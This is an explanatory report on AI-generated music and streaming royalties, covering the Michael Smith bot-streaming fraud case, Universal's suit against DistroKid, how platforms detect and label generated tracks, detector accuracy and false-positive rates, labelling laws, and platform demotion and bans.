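Smith's harder problem was hiding the plays. Spread over 100 songs, 661,440 streams a day would come to about 6,600 per song, which would look suspicious for an unknown artist, but spread over 100,000 songs they would come to fewer than seven each. In 2018 Smith told two associates that they needed "a TON of content with small amounts of Streams".

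Smith's own catalogue was much too small. He used a music publicist's catalogue and tried selling fake plays to other musicians, but neither gave him enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the chief executive of an AI music company, which agreed the following year to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. He was to pay the company $2,000 a month or 15% of the streaming revenue, whichever was higher. He gave the songs randomly generated titles and artist names, including "Zygotic Washstands" and "Calorie Event".

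By June 2019 the tracks had 88 million streams and were earning about $110,000 a month. Smith asked for another 10,000 songs so he could "spread this out more".

Songs are easier to get now. At Suno's current prices, subscribers pay 40 to 50 cents for each song they can release, which 80 to 100 plays would cover at Smith's rate. Suno's download limits would slow down someone trying to copy him, since getting 100,000 songs in a month would take 5,000 of its cheaper subscriptions. But those subscriptions would cost only $40,000, a small part of what he could earn from his bots in a year.

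In March 2018 a distributor warned Smith that one of his songs showed signs of streaming abuse, and in October it said it planned to remove all his releases. He denied everything. *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), from the news site Novaknown, reports that the Mechanical Licensing Collective, which pays songwriters for streams in the United States, later withheld its payments. The streaming services kept paying him until prosecutors charged him in September 2024.

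Novaknown also reports that in April 2023 Smith's tracks had 80.9 million streams from YouTube Music family plans, while Taylor Swift's entire catalogue had 9.3 million. The comparison covers only family plans, which Smith typically bought for his bots, so it doesn't show that he had more streams than Swift overall.

Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud in March 2026. On October 6, Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026). Prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. The indictment put his royalties at more than $10 million, but he agreed to give up about $8.1 million.

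His lawyers called the losses "a drop in an ocean" and argued that no individual artist had suffered meaningful financial harm. Koeltl replied, "The victims are the artists." The lawyers' point about individual losses is reasonable. McEvoy reports that streaming brought in more than $20 billion worldwide in 2024, and the fraud took $8.1 million over seven years, or about 0.006% of that amount per year. Spread evenly, it would have cost a musician who earned $10,000 a year about 60 cents annually. Those small losses still added up to $8.1 million, and none would have been large enough to give anyone a reason to investigate.

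Cooke writes that this was the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. This one case can show how the method works, but not how many other people use it.

### Universal's lawsuit against DistroKid

Record companies want distributors to stop more of this material before it reaches streaming services. On September 15, 2026, Universal Music Group, the largest record company, sued the distributor DistroKid in federal court in Delaware. Universal called DistroKid an "AI-slop pipeline", according to Law360's *UMG Says DistroKid Is Copyright-Infringing 'AI-Slop Pipeline'*.

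DistroKid works with more than four million artists and says it delivers about 40% of all new music. Universal alleges that DistroKid floods services with slop while presenting itself as an ally against it, and that this diverts royalties from legitimate artists. The copyright part of the case concerns sped-up and slowed-down copies of Universal's recordings. Universal alleges that DistroKid kept distributing some of these copies after acknowledging that it lacked the rights. Universal says the case "is not about" clearly labelled AI music.

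Universal listed 1,000 recordings, which it called "the tip of the iceberg". Statutory damages for those recordings could reach $150 million, though the company hasn't asked for a particular sum.

On December 4, DistroKid asked the court to dismiss Universal Music's lawsuit (Boles, 2026, *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit*). DistroKid calls the claim that it doesn't filter uploads adequately "flat-out wrong". It says Universal points to only five instances, among tens of millions of recordings, in which DistroKid kept distributing tracks that streaming services hadn't flagged. It argues that Universal's own distribution businesses, including CD Baby, would face the same objections. It also says it has no reason to welcome abusers, because it charges a flat fee however much a customer uploads.

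The flat fee weakens the accusation but doesn't disprove it. Customers who upload in bulk still pay the fee, and checking each extra track costs DistroKid money and brings in none. Universal also alleges that DistroKid tolerates unauthorised uploads because a bigger catalogue raises the company's market value (Houghton, 2026, *UMG Sues DistroKid For Alleged AI 'Slop' and Copyright Theft*). The investment firm CVC agreed in July to buy a majority stake in DistroKid.

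DistroKid also argues, less convincingly, that Universal has more to gain from fake plays than any distributor, because Universal's recordings make up about 35% of the market. But fake plays add only the bots' subscription fees to a pro-rata pool, so they barely enlarge it. Universal would gain from fake plays of its own recordings but lose from fake plays of anyone else's. In the example above, a company with 35% of the streams of non-generated tracks would lose almost $600,000 if the service paid for all the fake plays of generated tracks.

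The court hasn't ruled on the motion, and Universal's reply is due on January 15, 2027. Universal settled a similar case against Believe and its distributor TuneCore in April 2026, on terms that neither side disclosed.

In October, Sony and Universal asked a court in New York to make DistroKid hand over data for their lawsuit against Suno, which is separate from the Delaware case. They want to know how many tracks DistroKid's software flagged as AI-generated each month and how much those tracks earned in royalties. They hope to show that Suno's output harms the market for human music, which would undermine Suno's defence that its training was fair use. DistroKid replied that it is a third party in that lawsuit and will cooperate with the legal process. Sony isn't a party to the Delaware case, despite the headline of Houghton's *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* (2026).

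Those royalty figures would be better evidence about pay than any upload count because they would show how much services paid for generated songs, including payments for any fake plays the services failed to catch.

Houghton cites an analysis of 1,743 AI-generated tracks which found that DistroKid had delivered about 78% of those with an identifiable distributor, roughly twice its share of new music. A cheap service with unlimited uploads would attract people who release a lot of songs even if its checks were as good as anyone's, so the gap doesn't show that DistroKid is unusually careless.

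Stricter checks can also cost human musicians money. After Universal's claims, DistroKid removed what it called a small number of recordings. ROMBO Magazine's *DistroKid Removes Independent Artists' Albums Amid UMG Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the removals left independent artists, including Josh Sahunta in Nashville, with frozen royalties and no explanation of what they had allegedly copied.

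### How video and books differ

The creator of an ordinary YouTube video gets a share of the money from the ads shown with it. A generated video doesn't reduce the rate that other videos earn, although it may take viewers from them. Someone who makes slop doesn't need bots if YouTube's recommender supplies real viewers. Kapwing roughly estimates that 278 slop channels earn $117 million a year, which suggests that slop can pay well.

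YouTube Shorts works more like music streaming. Ads run between clips in the feed, so YouTube pools the revenue and divides the creators' portion by views. A popular generated Short therefore leaves other creators with a smaller share, even when every view is genuine.

A song on YouTube can earn money from both subscriptions and advertising. *YouTube cuts fully AI music from subscription payouts* (Boles, 2026) reports that YouTube plans to stop paying subscription royalties on fully AI-generated songs, but they can still earn advertising money if they meet its originality rules.

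Amazon's Kindle Unlimited also pays from a shared pool, but divides it according to how many pages subscribers read. Amazon sets the size of the pool each month. If a reader gives up on page 10 of a 300-page book, the author receives a thirtieth of what a complete reading would pay, so a dull generated book earns little even if its cover attracts a lot of people. On most music services, by contrast, a song counts as a full stream after about 30 seconds, so one that a listener abandons after a minute earns as much as one she plays to the end.

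Publishers can still cheat. When Amazon began paying by the page in 2015, it measured reading by the furthest page a reader had reached, so some publishers put a link at the front of a book that took readers straight to the end.

Outright book sales don't draw on a shared pool of money, so a generated book reduces another author's income only if it replaces a sale. Generated work may already be replacing human work more in books than in music. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample of self-published genre novels, books with substantial AI text made up about 20% of sales by the second quarter of 2026. Genuine plays of generated songs made up less than 0.5% of streams on Deezer. The gap is very large, although the two measures aren't equivalent, since many of those novels probably included a good deal of human work.

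### Forecasts of creators' losses

Morgan Hayduk runs Beatdapp, a company that sells streaming fraud detection. In 2025 he estimated that the music industry was losing "a billion dollars minimum". He told McEvoy that each percentage point of market share was worth a couple of hundred million dollars, so a billion dollars would be about five points.

Hayduk started from Deezer's finding that 18% of uploads were AI-generated, which he thought was broadly true of other services. That figure doesn't measure generated tracks' share of the market. At 1% to 3% of streams, they would take $200 million to $600 million of the $20 billion in streaming revenue if services paid for every fake play, and much less if services caught most fake plays.

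A billion dollars is more plausible as an estimate of all streaming fraud. If 8% of streams everywhere were fake and services paid for all of them, fraudsters would take $1.6 billion. But services catch some fake streams, and by Deezer's figures, most fake streams would be of music that isn't fully AI-generated.

The consultancy PMP Strategy and CISAC, the international confederation of songwriters' and other authors' societies, project that AI could put nearly 25% of creators' revenues, or about €4 billion, at risk by 2028, Music In Africa reports. Revenue at risk will not necessarily be lost, and CISAC has an interest in drawing attention to the threat because its members collect royalties for creators.

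Generated tracks would take a quarter of a streaming royalty pool through dilution alone only if they received about a quarter of the paid streams. In April 2026, genuine plays of generated tracks made up 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams on Deezer. To reach 25% by the end of 2028, that share would have to multiply by 4.5 to 7 every year. Deezer's figures don't show whether it is growing.

Creators could still lose a lot of income outside streaming. A composer who writes background music for advertisements loses the whole fee if the client generates a track instead, and streaming data wouldn't show that loss.

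## How platforms detect and label generated work

A platform that wants to label AI-generated work can ask the uploader, read data that the generator attached to the file, or run detection software on the file itself. Uploaders can lie, the attached data often gets lost, and detectors make mistakes, so one service can label a song that another leaves unlabeled.

### Declarations by uploaders

When a musician sends a song to a distributor, the upload form may ask whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the lyrics. The distributor passes the answers, along with the title and credits, to the streaming service, which can show them to listeners. Truthful answers can disclose uses of AI that nobody could detect from the recording, such as lyrics written by a chatbot or a melody that AI suggested and a band then played.

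But many declarations are wrong. Kielty (2026) reports in *Nearly 40% of New Music Released Was AI-Generated, a New Study Finds* that uploaders labelled about a third of AI-generated or AI-assisted tracks as human-made. If such tracks are nearly 40% of new music, about 13% of all new releases were falsely declared. Some of these may be honest mistakes, since a singer who used AI only to mix a song could reasonably call it human-made. Others are probably deliberate, because uploaders who declare AI use can now lose recommendations or royalties.

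Companies also disagree about who should label generated work. Water & Music's *Who's responsible for labeling AI music?* calls this dispute a "proxy war" for control of the business. Houghton reports that Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns on copyright, told The Guardian that platforms still rely too heavily on voluntary disclosure.

### Data that the generator attaches

Provenance data records how a file was made. The best-known format comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). According to Water & Music, the coalition introduced its framework in 2021, and its backers include Adobe and Microsoft. A generator that uses the format records which tool made the file and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Editing programs can add entries. A platform can then check the signature to see who signed the record and whether anyone has altered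 it.

A valid provenance record is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, but a missing one doesn't show whether a work was generated, because many generators don't add a record and many programs discard it when they convert a file. A song also goes through a distributor before it reaches a streaming service, and listeners benefit from the record only if both companies keep it.

Platforms may ignore C2PA data even when an uploaded file contains it. In October 2025 The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with this data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see the notice.

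Some developers also use watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the sound or picture. Google puts one called SynthID in the output of its music and video generators. A watermark survives conversion better than an attached record, but a platform needs the right software to read it. Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin suggest in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (2025) that watermarks could stop most casual users from passing off generated songs, though they call the technique far from flawless. Watermarking also depends on developers being willing to use it.

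### How software finds traces in the sound

A detector can score an audio file without anyone's cooperation, and the service flags tracks that score above a threshold.

Most music generators work in two stages. A model composes the song as a sequence of compressed codes, then a separate decoder expands the codes into a waveform, the tens of thousands of numbers per second that make up a digital recording. Afchar and colleagues looked for traces of the decoder, regardless of how the music sounded.

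Researchers ran each of 25,000 real tracks through nine versions of the software that compresses and decodes music, without asking a model to compose anything. This gave every real track nine copies with the same tune, performance and file format. Matching the tracks avoided the common mistake of testing detection software on real and generated music that differ in other ways. If the real tracks are mostly classical and the generated ones are mostly pop, for example, the software can score well just by recognising classical music.

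A simple neural network distinguished the real tracks from the copies 99.8% of the time, using clips of less than a second. It also recognised 99.9% of clips from MusicGen, a complete music generator from Meta, although it had trained only on the copies. MusicGen uses the Encodec decoder, which was among those in the training data.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025), also from Deezer's researchers, explains where the traces come from. A decoder increases the number of values in several steps. At each step it inserts zeros between the existing values and then smooths the result with a short filter. As a side effect, inserting zeros repeats the signal's whole frequency spectrum at regular intervals at higher frequencies.

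Music has most of its energy at low frequencies, and the decoder's own calculations tend to add a spike at 0 Hz. Each repetition of the spectrum contains another copy of that spike, and the filter is too short to remove them all. If the values arrive at a rate of *f* per second and a step multiplies their number by *k*, the spikes appear at

0, *f*, 2*f*, … up to ⌊*k*/2⌋ × *f*

where ⌊*k*/2⌋ means half of *k*, rounded down. A step that multiplies the number of values by eight therefore produces five spikes.

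The next step repeats all of those spikes. Encodec has four steps, which multiply the number of values by 8, 5, 4 and 2, for a total of 320. This produces 320/2 + 1 = 161 spikes. In a recording with 48,000 values a second, the spikes are 150 Hz apart. They are small and usually inaudible, but their regular spacing makes them easy for software to find.

The positions of the spikes depend on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. The researchers trained one decoder design four times, using three music collections and different random starting points, and the spikes appeared in the same places each time. A developer therefore can't remove them just by training on more or better music.

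To find the spikes, the detector averages the spectrum over the whole track, which blurs individual notes into a smooth slope. It subtracts the slope, keeps the frequencies between about 5,000 and 16,000 Hz, and uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to judge whether the remaining spikes match a known generator. The detector has about 10,000 parameters, compared with 20 million in the best model from *SONICS*, so a service can practically run it on every upload.

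### Generators that the software doesn't know

The table shows how many tracks each of these two detectors recognised as generated. Udio's versions are named after the length, in seconds, of the songs they make.

| Generator | In the training data? | Deezer's published method | *SONICS* model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suno 3.5 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Suno 3 | No | 100% | 96% |
| Suno 2 | No | 99.9% | 78% |
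| Udio 130 | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Udio 32 | No | 39.8% | 96% |

Suno probably kept a similar decoder across these versions, while Udio may have changed its design. The *SONICS* model did much better on Udio 32, so it must also be using some other clue, which was less reliable for early Suno songs.

Afchar and colleagues found an even larger drop when they trained their neural network on one family of decoders and tested it on another. It usually detected almost none of the generated tracks. Random guessing would have caught half, so the network was evidently classifying every track as human-made unless it detected a trace like those in its training data. An unfamiliar generator therefore mostly causes the network to miss AI tracks, not to flag human-made ones. This also means that a score of 60% can't be read as "60% AI".

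Detectors also go out of date as new generators are released. In *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) tested the *SONICS* model on songs from Suno 5, which it had not been trained on. Its F1 score was 0.36, compared with 0.97 on Suno 3.5. F1 accounts for both missed tracks and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Deezer's earlier method scored 0.998 after the researchers retrained it on Suno 5.

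Retraining takes little compute. Dugelay and colleagues' small detector trains in less than five minutes on an ordinary graphics card. But the company first needs examples from the new generator, so songs can get through in the meantime. Afchar and colleagues compare the job to updating antivirus software.

People can also hide the traces, deliberately or not, by altering a file after generating it. Detection is also difficult on television, where music often plays under speech. *Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (2026) describes reliable detection in such settings as unresolved. Music also has no decoder trace if AI writes only the notes and ordinary instruments or music software play them. Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer's researchers acknowledged that their tool focuses on generators that produce waveforms.

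### An independent test

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, October 2026) tested 11 detectors using more than 361,000 tracks, including output from ten generators. When the test tracks came from the same generators and collections of human music that the detectors had trained on, the best detectors were 99.5% to 99.8% accurate, with human and generated tracks weighted equally. Deezer's published method was 97.6% accurate.

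The researchers also ran detectors on 8,672 recordings uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010. No modern generator existed then, so every recording flagged as AI-generated was a mistake. Deezer's method correctly left 94.4% of the recordings unflagged. The next two methods left 80% and 76% unflagged, and the rest left fewer than 60%.

*A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* reports that Deezer's method wrongly flagged 0.03% of human tracks, compared with 5.6% in Liu and colleagues' test. Both tests used human tracks from the Free Music Archive, but in the first the detector had trained on other tracks from the archive, while Liu and colleagues had trained it on different collections. The tests differ in other ways, but unfamiliar human music seems to be a serious problem for detectors, just as unfamiliar generators are.

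Deezer's live system presumably trains on far more music than either research version, so the 5.6% is a reason for caution about the method, not an estimate of how many musicians Deezer flags. An auditor could check the live system the same way, by running it on a large sample of pre-2020 recordings and counting the flags.

Liu and colleagues also tested Ircam Amplify's commercial detector, which Tidal uses, and it caught only 71% of generated tracks. Their other figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 45 of 1,990 human tracks, or 2.3%, more than a hundred times the maximum rate that Ircam Amplify claims. But the researchers gave it ten-second excerpts and chose the threshold themselves, and only about a ninth of the generated tracks came from Suno or Udio. Tidal can check whole songs and set a stricter threshold. *ArtifactBench* (2026) warns against comparing detectors' published accuracy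 because researchers use different excerpt lengths, training data and ways of turning scores into decisions.

### What happens to wrongly flagged musicians

Deezer received about 95,000 human tracks and 75,000 generated ones a day in April 2026. The table shows the effect of different false-positive rates at that volume, assuming the detector catches 99.8% of generated tracks, as Deezer says its own does. The lowest rate is the maximum given in Deezer's *Detect AI music*, and the 0.03% and 5.6% rates come from the two tests of Deezer's published method.

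| False-positive rate | Human tracks flagged a day | Human tracks flagged a year | Share of all flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 3,500 | 0.01% |
| 0.03% | 29 | 10,400 | 0.04% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 34,700 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 950 | 347,000 | 1.3% |
| 5.6% | 5,320 | 1.9 million | 6.6% |

Even with a 1% false-positive rate, nearly 99 flags in 100 would be right, because so many of the uploads are generated. The same detector's flags would be much less reliable for a record label whose artists rarely use generators. If only 100 of the label's 10,000 tracks were generated, the detector would flag about 100 tracks correctly and 99 wrongly, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

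A musician's risk of being wrongly flagged also grows with the number of songs she releases. If the software wrongly flags 1% of human-made songs and the errors are independent, a musician who releases 12 songs has an 11% chance of having at least one flagged. But the errors may not be independent. If her equipment or her way of preparing files produces peaks like a decoder's, the software could flag everything she releases.

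Dugelay and colleagues write that a false positive can irreparably damage a musician's income and reputation, and that people should review a detector's results before a service acts on them. But reviewers would also have to handle dishonest appeals. Suppose a false-positive rate of 0.1% leads a service to wrongly flag 95 musicians a day, and all of them appeal. If 1% of the people whose tracks the service flagged correctly also appeal, they add about 750 appeals a day, nearly eight for every honest one. At half an hour per appeal, handling them all would take 53 full-time reviewers.

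Running the same detector again would usually give the same answer, so reviewers need other evidence. A musician might send the project file from her recording software, separate recordings of each instrument, early drafts or a video of a performance. A professional studio probably keeps all of these, but someone who recorded a song on a phone may have only the finished file. Even then, an old release date would quickly settle whether the song was AI-generated.

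Reviewers also have to decide what the label means. Deezer's tag describes music as AI-generated, and its announcements refer to "fully" generated tracks. But its head of research, Manuel Moussallam, said in TechRadar's *What we're really fighting is people scripting computers* that the software measures the strength of traces of AI generation and can't establish that a song is fully generated. It also can't tell whether the traces come from the voice or the instruments. He said strong traces are starting to appear in human musicians' work, and his team is trying to analyse each part of a recording separately.

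A singer who records her own voice over a generated backing track might get the same tag as someone who typed one prompt. If she appealed, the tag wouldn't simply be a detector error, because the backing track was generated.

Detectors can also miss generated music. In a test by Liu and colleagues, a generator remixed human compositions following advice from professional musicians. Deezer's published method missed 37% of these tracks and Ircam Amplify missed 40%, while the best detector caught them all.

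### The labels in use

The table compares the main labels. Two of them give the audience no information about how a work was made, because Spotify's AI Persona badge describes only the performer and readers can't see Amazon's disclosure.

| Label | Who supplies the information | Who can see it | Does it cover AI-assisted work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer's AI tag | Deezer's detector | Listeners | Not intentionally |
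| Spotify's AI Persona badge | The artist or Spotify | Listeners, on the artist's profile | It concerns the artist's identity, not the songs |
| Spotify's AI Credits | The artist, voluntarily | Listeners, in the song's credits | Yes |
| Apple Music's tags | Record labels and distributors | Listeners, as Apple introduces its "Made With AI" label | Yes, if AI made a substantial part |
| YouTube's label | The uploader, or sometimes YouTube | Viewers, often only in the description | Yes, if the result looks realistic |
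| TikTok's label | The uploader, provenance data or TikTok | Viewers, on the video | Yes, if AI changed it significantly |
| Amazon's disclosure for self-published books | The publisher | Amazon only | No |
| The Authors Guild's "Human Authored" mark | The author | Readers, on the book | It allows minor uses such as spellchecking |

In June 2025, Deezer began tagging albums that include fully generated tracks (Jaime.Deezer, 2025, *Deezer Just Rolled Out the World's First AI Music Tagging System*). It has since tagged more than 14 million albums, Wendel reports. Since June 2026, its free online detector has also let people check playlists from 20 services (Deezer, 2026), so Spotify users can find out whether their playlists include generated tracks, which Spotify doesn't show.

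Spotify began letting artists identify themselves as AI Personas on August 11, 2026, with badges due to appear from mid-September. Carman (2026) reports in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* that Spotify also looks for undeclared profiles with "photorealistic AI-generated identities". According to Gomez Sarmiento, Spotify notifies the people behind those profiles and lets them appeal, and listeners can see whether the artist or Spotify applied the badge.

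The badge can produce results listeners may not expect. A real woman who releases only Suno songs under her own name and photograph isn't an AI Persona, but a band that records every note itself and uses invented, realistic faces might be. Spotify has a practical reason for this choice, since it is easier to establish whether a singer exists than how much of a song AI made. Appeals also need different evidence, such as identification or a record of concerts. But someone who wants to avoid generated music would have to check the song's credits too, which depend on voluntary declaration.

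YouTube requires uploaders to disclose when they have used AI to generate or alter realistic scenes. They don't have to disclose clearly unrealistic animation or AI help with a script, so a viewer could watch many generated cartoons without seeing a label, even if every uploader followed the rule. YouTube puts the label in the expanded description for most subjects, and adds a more prominent one on the video for sensitive subjects such as health and elections. TikTok's rule also focuses on realistic material, but TikTok puts the label on the video itself.

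Amazon distinguishes between AI-generated and AI-assisted books unusually strictly. It counts text as generated if AI wrote it, even if the publisher then edited it heavily. Someone who wrote the text and used AI to improve it doesn't need to declare anything. Amazon doesn't publish these declarations, so some authors advertise that they didn't use AI. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, licenses its "Human Authored" mark to authors who state that a person wrote the book.

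That mark depends on the author's honesty, just as a declaration of AI use does. Its one advantage is that an honest author has a reason to apply for it. A missing mark doesn't mean much, because most human authors have never applied.

A label can also be available but hard to find. After The Velvet Sundown's origin became public, the band described itself as an AI project in its Spotify biography, but Stuff (2025) noted that listeners had to search for it.

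### The leaked record-company study

A leaked study by one of the three major record companies found that well-known AI-generated acts, including Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue, were labelled on one service but not on another. The Guardian reported on the study in December 2026 without naming the company. Lee (2026) lists the services involved as Deezer, Tidal, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube in *Music streaming platforms failed to label AI-generated songs, leaked report shows*.

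In June, a Music Business Worldwide writer described in *Label the slop* hearing a song by an act called Sunlashed in a clothes shop a few weeks earlier and looking it up. The writer reported that Deezer had tagged it as AI-generated, but that Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no label.

Houghton reports that the study rated Deezer the most consistent of the services. Deezer told The Guardian that tracks can still get past its detector if uploaders remove the traces, and that a future update would probably catch the tracks in question. YouTube added the missing labels itself, while Apple Music left that to the record companies and distributors. Tidal, which was about to ban generated music, didn't reply.

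Spotify answered that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its playlists or automatic recommendations. It labels only the AI Personas that could pass for people, but this rule doesn't explain all of the missing labels, because some of the unlabelled acts presented themselves as human.

The study is evidence that well-known acts go unlabelled, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because a record company chose the examples. The company also has a commercial interest in making generated competitors easier to recognise.

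Still, popular acts should be the easiest to label. Genuine listening to generated music is concentrated on a few viral tracks, so a small team that checked the most-played suspicious acts by hand could label much of the generated music people hear. By comparison, improving a detector from 99.8% to 99.9% would catch about 90 more tracks a day at Deezer, most of which nobody would play.

### What the law requires

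The European Union's AI Act puts most of the responsibility for labeling generated work on the companies that make generators. Article 50 requires them to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing are exempt. The transparency duties start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks.

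People and businesses that use a generator professionally have a narrower duty. They must disclose deepfakes, which the Act defines as generated or altered images, sound or video that resemble existing people, places or events and falsely appear authentic. If a work is evidently artistic or fictional, they can disclose this without spoiling the audience's enjoyment, so a film could presumably do it in the credits. They must also disclose generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

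Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires Suno to mark the file of a generated song, but it doesn't require Spotify to show a label. The uploader's duty to disclose could depend on whether an invented singer "resembles" an existing person. Article 50 doesn't require a novelist who publishes a romance written by a chatbot to tell her readers.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, normally require companies that provide generators to add both a label that people can see or hear and metadata in the file that identifies it as generated. Users who publish generated material on a platform must declare it, and the platform must check. The platform labels an item as generated if it finds the metadata, as possibly generated if it finds only a user's declaration, and as suspected of being generated if it finds neither but detects signs of AI.

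The Chinese system therefore shows the audience how strong the evidence is. Most other systems have only one label, so a musician whom a detector has flagged gets the same label as one who declared using AI. Spotify's badge is a partial exception because listeners can see who applied it.

California has passed a law that combines elements of both. It requires large generators to put hidden data in the images, video and audio they produce, and from 2027 large social media platforms must show users any provenance data they find. These laws will help with honest users and large companies, but a model's output won't be labeled at the source if its developer ignores the law.

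### Whether labels change what people choose

Deezer reports strong public support for labels, and in laboratory experiments people give work lower ratings when it is labeled as AI-generated. It is much less clear whether labels change what people play or buy.

Labels don't necessarily put off buyers. Total sales rose on the stock-image marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied after it began allowing AI-generated images, even though artists had to label them and customers could filter them out. But buyers there wanted useful pictures and may have cared little about who made them. The study also had no unlabelled AI images for comparison, so sales might have been higher without the labels.

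In a randomised experiment that Luo, Tong and colleagues published in 2019, a financial company made sales calls to about 6,200 customers. When the company disclosed at the start of a call that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. The customers were spending money and didn't know they were in an experiment, so this is stronger evidence about real choices than a rating in a laboratory. But people may have hung up because they disliked automated sales calls, and a song is very different from a financial product.

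Deezer has labelled generated tracks since June 2025, but its streaming figures can't show whether the labels lead people to play those tracks less. Most plays of the tracks are fake, and Deezer's decision not to recommend them would reduce genuine plays even if nobody noticed the labels.

A label's effect must also depend on how many people see it. In the 2026 Deezer/Ipsos survey, 43% of streaming users said they would skip a fully generated song. If they all did, a label that every user saw before playing the song would cut its audience by 43%. A label in a description that only one listener in ten opens would cut it by about 4%, and someone listening from another room wouldn't see either label.

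## Demotion, exclusion from payment and bans

Labels let people decide whether to play a generated song. Many platforms also restrict generated work by recommending it less, refusing to pay for it or refusing to carry it. The table gives one example of each measure, from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Example | What triggers it | What the uploader loses | What people can still find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
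| User filter | Deezer's search filter, due in December 2026 | A user turns it on, and Deezer's detector has flagged the song | Searches by that user | Everything, with the filter off |
| Removal from recommendations | Spotify's rule on AI personas, August 2026 | The artist declares a persona, or Spotify identifies one | Plays from automatic queues and Spotify's own playlists | The songs, by searching for or following the artist |
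| Loss of payment | YouTube's subscription payouts, December 2026 | YouTube identifies a track as fully AI-generated | Subscription income | The songs |
| Limit on uploads | Amazon's cap on self-published books, September 2023 | A publisher tries to add more than three titles in a day | Speed | All the books |
| Ban | Tidal, from December 9, 2026 | Detection software or the track's own data identifies it as fully AI-generated | All plays and income on Tidal | AI-assisted songs, and any generated ones that Tidal misses |

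### Filters that users control

Deezer's filter will hide fully generated songs from the search results of users who turn it on. Houghton (2026), in *Spotify Excludes 50M AI Slop Tracks from Recommendations*, described the filter in October as already available, but Boles reports that Deezer promised it for the end of the year. Since November 2025, TikTok has had a slider in its topic settings that lets users ask for more or less AI-generated video, though even the lowest setting doesn't remove it completely.

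With a filter, the uploader loses only the users who turn it on, and most of them would probably have skipped the work anyway. Detector mistakes also do relatively little harm. If a tenth of users turned the filter on, a wrongly flagged singer would disappear only from those users' searches.

But people have to find the setting first. In the 2026 Deezer/Ipsos survey, 41% of streaming users wanted a filter, but people often leave settings as they are, so many fewer may use one. Kapwing audited TikTok six months after the slider appeared, but it looked at what a new user sees and didn't test the slider's effect. A simple test would be to open two new accounts, set the slider to its lowest position on one of them, and compare the feeds.

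### Removal from recommendations

Deezer tags fully generated tracks and keeps them out of its algorithmic recommendations and editors' playlists, as The Fader (2026) reports. The exclusion depends only on the detector's result, regardless of the song's quality or popularity. Deezer withholds payment for fraudulent plays but still pays for genuine ones.

Spotify's narrower rule of August 2026 leaves AI personas out of automatic recommendations and editors' playlists by default, though Spotify may still recommend a persona's songs to listeners who follow it. The company said it would first review profiles above certain unspecified audience thresholds. A persona with few listeners could therefore avoid both the badge and the exclusion unless the person behind it came forward.

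The rule depends on who the artist appears to be. Suno songs released under a real person's name can still appear in recommendations, as long as Spotify doesn't classify them as slop or spam. Other descriptions of the policy are broader. Houghton reports that Spotify excludes fully synthetic tracks from editorial playlists, and Spotify referred to AI-generated music in general in its reply to The Guardian. In its August post, Spotify committed only to excluding personas and trying to exclude "spam, slop, or low-effort content".

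Eleven months earlier, Spotify had written that it treated all music equally, "regardless of the tools used to make it", and wouldn't demote tracks because their makers disclosed using AI. The persona rule is technically compatible with that promise because it applies to profiles, not tracks. But artists who declare a persona now lose recommendations for it, which gives others a reason to say nothing and see whether Spotify finds them.

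### Spotify's 50 million and 75 million tracks

On October 20, 2026, Spotify published two totals that press reports have often confused. EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026) separates them. Spotify had excluded more than 50 million tracks from recommendations during 2026 because it considered them slop or spam, and many are still on the service. It had also removed more than 75 million tracks from the service for serious or repeated violations of its rules.

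Neither total is a count of AI-generated music. Spotify's examples of spam include mass uploads, duplicates, artificially short tracks and titles written to manipulate search results, all of which can involve human recordings. AI detection is one of the signals Spotify uses, along with upload patterns, track data and listeners' reactions. Stereogum's *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "No single signal catches slop or spam on its own."

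Several outlets reported the figures differently. Giella (2026), in *Tidal Music takes a stand against AI music*, wrote that Spotify had removed 75 million "AI tracks". The headline of Paul's *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’* (2026) is ambiguous because "AI-generated" could also describe the spam. Landymore described the 50 million as AI-generated spam, which also goes further than Spotify's wording.

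Spotify had already announced in September 2025 that it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous twelve months. It gave no period for the 2026 total, so the two figures may include many of the same tracks, and adding them to get 150 million would be a mistake.

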